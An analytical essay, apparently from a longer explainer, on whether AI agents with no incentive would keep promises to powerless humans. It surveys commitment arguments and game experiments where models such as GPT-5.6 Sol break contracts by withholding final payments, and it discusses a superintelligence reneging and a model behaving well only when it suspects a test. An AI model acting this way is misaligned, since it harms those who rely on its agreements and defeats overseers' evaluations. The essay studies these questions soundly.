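The protections considered so far all give AI agents something to lose by mistreating humans, such as trade with one another or the security of their own property. Now suppose they have nothing to lose. The AI side makes 100 a period without humans, no other agent minds what it does, and it has promised humans 5 a period. It will pay only if it is disposed to, or if something it can't undo already forces it to.

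An AI side might dislike breaking its word, as many people do. Let h be the most it would give up each period to avoid being in breach. The earlier limit on what it will pay then becomes

t ≤ δ(s + d) + h,

so when s and d are both 0, it will pay up to h.

The discount factor δ multiplies s and d because humans can withdraw or retaliate only after a breach. It doesn't multiply h, because the discomfort starts with the breach. Human threats don't increase h. An agreement that rests on h doesn't depend on what the AI side would lose in future dealings, so it is not self-enforcing.

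Discomfort at breaking the promise protects the agreement much less if it fades. Suppose the AI side feels it only once, by an amount worth 20. At δ = 0.95, permanently ending a payment of 1 per period saves 20 in present value, so the AI side would stop making any larger payment. The more patient the AI side is, the more it values future savings, and the smaller the payment that one-time discomfort can sustain.

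Keeping promises also differs from caring about humans. An AI that cared about them might pay without having promised anything, and it might break a promise if it thought it knew better what was good for them. (Mohseni's calculation of how aligned an independent AI would have to be concerns care, and leaves out any wish to keep promises.)

The other possibility is that the party binds itself in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. When he begs them to let him go, they tie him tighter. The ropes hold because the crew are stronger than one bound man and the wax in their ears keeps them from hearing the song.

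A promise to humans would need a similar crew, one that stays both strong enough and willing to compel the AI side. If the enforcer is another AI with nothing to gain, like the pledge holder described earlier, humans depend on its disposition instead of the payer's. An enforcer with even a 1 percent chance of failing each year has only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century.

A constraint built into an AI needs no outside enforcer, but it binds the AI only if the AI can't remove it. An AI that could rewrite its own code but chose not to would be keeping the agreement because it was disposed to.

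### Would a superintelligence value its promises?

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, considers a young AI that doesn't care what humans want and that humans could still shut down. Humans offer to let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In return, it promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future humans would like. If Anyone Builds It predicts that the AI would break this promise because it wouldn't value keeping promises for their own sake and would have no practical reason to keep this one.

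People sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them, out of a sense of honour. Keeping promises usually helps people by earning them a good reputation, but natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than honesty only when reputation was at stake. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's internal numbers during training, would produce the same general dislike. A capable AI could work out when honesty benefited it and be honest only then. Even human honour often fails when one side is much stronger, as the removal of Native nations showed.

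But training could also favour a simple, general rule of keeping agreements. Developers train AI systems on human writing, much of which praises people who keep their word, and they can reward a system for doing what it agreed to do. A system that learned this rule might apply it to everyone, including people who could no longer reward it. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals for this sort of reason. It expects the habit to fail in a superintelligence or to turn into something strange, just as tastes that once helped people survive now draw them to ice cream. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so both this prediction and the hope that the habit would last are untested.

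The size of the payment matters too. A faint wish to keep promises probably wouldn't secure a large part of the universe, but an h of 0.1 would protect a payment of 0.1. *If Anyone Builds It* denies that a superintelligence would give up even a small amount to keep its word, which would be true only if h were almost exactly zero.

### Would it have a reason to keep them?

The claim about incentives is harder to answer. Once humans can neither hurt nor help the AI, it loses nothing by breaking the promise, so it would have to bind itself beforehand. In one example on the site, a lab is negotiating with its AI while a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy them both. The AI would gain enormously from a promise the lab could believe, but the lab can't tell whether the AI has bound itself, is lying, or is wrong about what it will want later.

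*If Anyone Builds It* compares this to buying a used car. The car costs $8,000 and is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should pay only if it is at least 80 percent likely to work. A salesman who sees that the buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out a broken one. Likewise, an AI has a practical reason to become trustworthy only if humans could tell the difference and would refuse to release an untrustworthy one.

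AI agents may be able to make believable promises to one another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied programs that read each other's code before playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, no matter what the other does. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is different. Humans can't use this method with an AI because they don't understand its workings well enough to prove that it will cooperate.

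*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested a related idea with a powerless partner. One player, the dictator, reads the other's written strategy and decides alone whether to share or take everything. In tournaments, strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. A powerless player can therefore benefit from showing how it would behave if it had power. But sharing helps a dictator only if others will later judge its own strategy in the same way, and humans who will never be dictators can't do that.

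The AI side could still have a reason to pay humans if other AI agents cared about its reputation. Some deals between agents rely on trust because one side performs first and can't punish the other afterwards. By paying humans who can't punish it either, the AI side shows that it honours such deals. Suppose these deals are worth x a period to the AI side, and it would lose them all if it broke its promise to humans. It would then pay humans up to δx a period. At δ = 0.95, a payment of 5 requires deals worth at least 5.3 a period.

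x could easily be smaller than that. Agents that can read one another's code or hold pledges from one another have less need for trust, and they might conclude that the AI side cheats only humans. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that concern for their reputation evidently didn't make European powers keep their treaties with Native nations. A superintelligence with no equals would have no peers whose good opinion it needed. And where reputation does protect humans, the AI side gains something by paying them, so the agreement is self-enforcing in the usual sense.

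### How AI agents behave when the partner can respond

Experiments with current AI agents might reveal whether they have any disposition to keep agreements. Many can't, because cooperation also pays.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and another 54 played against each other. Each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round. Two players who cooperated got 30 points each, and two who cheated got 17 each. If only one cheated, the cheater got 37 and the other player got 0. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round at least about 90 percent of the time, and it rarely cheated first. People cooperated in 84 percent of rounds when they could chat with it before a game, compared with 49 percent without chat.

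A selfish player could have behaved as GPT-5.2 did. Cheating would have gained it 7 points once. If its partner never forgave it, it would then have lost 13 points in each later round, or an average of 52 in total. The threat may have been weaker in practice, because people who had threatened to punish cheating did so only about half the time.

Anwar and Georgalos also describe a 2023 experiment by Kasberger and colleagues in which two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates that barely changed with the chance of another round. This looks more like habit than calculation, since a calculating player's choices would depend heavily on that chance.

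In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) ran 1,224 games of various kinds between GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models, announcing in advance that each game would last ten rounds. They then studied the prisoner's dilemma more closely, adding simple programs as opponents. Mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points a round, and cheating a cooperator earned 10. Calculating players who know which round is last would cheat from the start, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

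GPT-4 scored 80 over ten rounds against a program that cooperated every time, which is possible only if GPT-4 never cheated. It passed up the 2 extra points it could have gained by cheating in the last round, when its opponent could no longer respond. But when another program cheated in the first round, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the program cooperated from then on. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its opponent would cheat once and otherwise cooperate, it cheated in all ten rounds. When they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it became more forgiving.

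### Agreements without a later reward

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, ran 27,000 single-round games with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, so there were no future rounds to influence their choices. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, players also choose how hard to work, which a contract can't control. The table shows how often they reached the best joint outcome.

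| Instruction to the models | No contract | Contract that nobody enforces | Contract that a program enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

The middle row is good evidence that these models had some disposition to keep agreements. Agreeing on a contract raised the rate from 9 to 89 percent, even though the models knew that nobody would enforce it and each would have scored more by cheating. The disposition was easy to override, since an instruction to maximise their own payoff brought the rate down to 10 percent. The models' partners were also still useful, because each player gained from the other's cooperation in the same round.

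Huang and colleagues also prove that when contracts can't cover every situation that matters, self-interested agents may lose benefits that no set of rules can recover. Agents that give enough weight to one another's welfare can avoid this loss. In the team's 900 longer games about a shared fishery, selfish agents tried to exceed their catch limit in 28 percent of rounds even when a program enforced it. The program kept them within the limit by blocking the excess.

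*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) comes closer to the case of a partner with nothing left to give. In its simulation, a customer and a supplier take turns paying and delivering over eleven weeks, and nobody enforces the contract. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were tested on 180 contracts and told to maximise their own utility. When the supplier was a program that kept the contract as long as the customer did, GPT-5.6 Sol broke it as customer in 90 percent of games, usually by withholding the final payment after all the goods had arrived. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with 366 on average, compared with 344 for a program that kept the contract.

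As suppliers, the three models broke between 16 and 42 percent of contracts. In one game, Claude Opus 5 stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, as Telser's rule predicts. The models broke contracts much less often when the researchers told them not to cheat first or told them they would deal with the same partner again.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, ran games in which one player sometimes stops needing the other partway through. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of itself on 80 small boards. Players cross coloured squares by paying chips of the same colour. Each lacks one of the colours, so they promise to pay for some of each other's moves. Without an enforced contract, players failed to keep 32 percent of these promises on average, sometimes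 because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B, a small open model.

On some boards, one player controls the squares next to the goal. Once it has secured its route, it no longer needs its partner, but the partner still needs chips from it. Players in this position failed to keep 30 percent of their promises. The failure rate was 21 percent in games where players could agree to share the points they earned for finishing. Since 30 percent is close to the overall average, these games give no clear sign that players became less reliable once they could do without their partner. But the two figures cover different boards, and most models played each board only once.

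On boards where one player could finish alone and the other couldn't, a contract that a program enforced square by square raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but hardly changed the stronger player's score.

Researchers have also given AI agents money to divide with someone who can't respond. A typical prompt, from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), tells the model to divide $100 and asks only for the amount it will give away. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) warns that small changes in wording can significantly affect such decisions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models with a reasoning mode gave more when researchers steered them towards sadness. These games measure generosity rather than promise-keeping, because the model hasn't promised anything.

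### A test with a partner who stops being useful

None of these experiments reproduces the position of a pensioner, who was useful when the agreement began, can't respond to a missed payment, and is supposed to receive money for years afterwards. An experiment based on the running example could. An AI agent makes 100 points a round alone and 110 with a partner, and agrees to pay the partner 5 a round for as long as the game lasts. In a round neither can predict, the extra 10 points disappear for good, and both players learn of it. From then on, the game has a 95 percent chance of continuing after each round.

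A purely self-interested agent would pay its partner while the partner was useful and stop immediately afterwards. If payments continued beyond that point, researchers could change one condition at a time to find out why.

| Change to the experiment | What it would help to distinguish |
|---|---|
| The agreement covers only the useful rounds | Keeping a promise from being generous |
| Other agents can see the payments | A disposition from concern for reputation |
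| The partner can still destroy 10 points a round | A disposition from fear of retaliation |
| The promised payment is 1 or 50 instead of 5 | A weak disposition from a strong one |
| The prompt tells the agent to maximise its own points | A firm disposition from one that a sentence can override |

### Why such games are weak evidence about stronger systems

Even a clear result from this experiment would reveal little about far more capable AI. Giving up 5 points in a game may not be much of a sacrifice for a model, but a superintelligence that left humans their land would be giving up something it could use.

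The games are also familiar to the models. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that developers train language models on economics textbooks and accounts of human economic behaviour. A model playing a prisoner's dilemma may therefore be repeating what it has read about the game, and it might behave differently in a situation nobody has written about. Hadfield and Koh think there is too little evidence about how even current models behave, and warn that findings about one generation may not hold for the next.

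A more capable system may also not regard its predecessor's promises as its own. *If Anyone Builds It* cautiously compares this to how most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. A young AI could be sincere and still be wrong about what its successor would do.

Finally, humans run these experiments while they can still retrain a model that cheats, or stop using it. A model that understood this would have a reason to keep its promises whenever it suspected a test, even if its partner in the game were powerless and it had no disposition to keep them otherwise. Studying how a model reaches its decisions might help to distinguish this motive from a real disposition to keep promises. Before relying on that disposition, humans would also need to know that it would last as the model became more capable.
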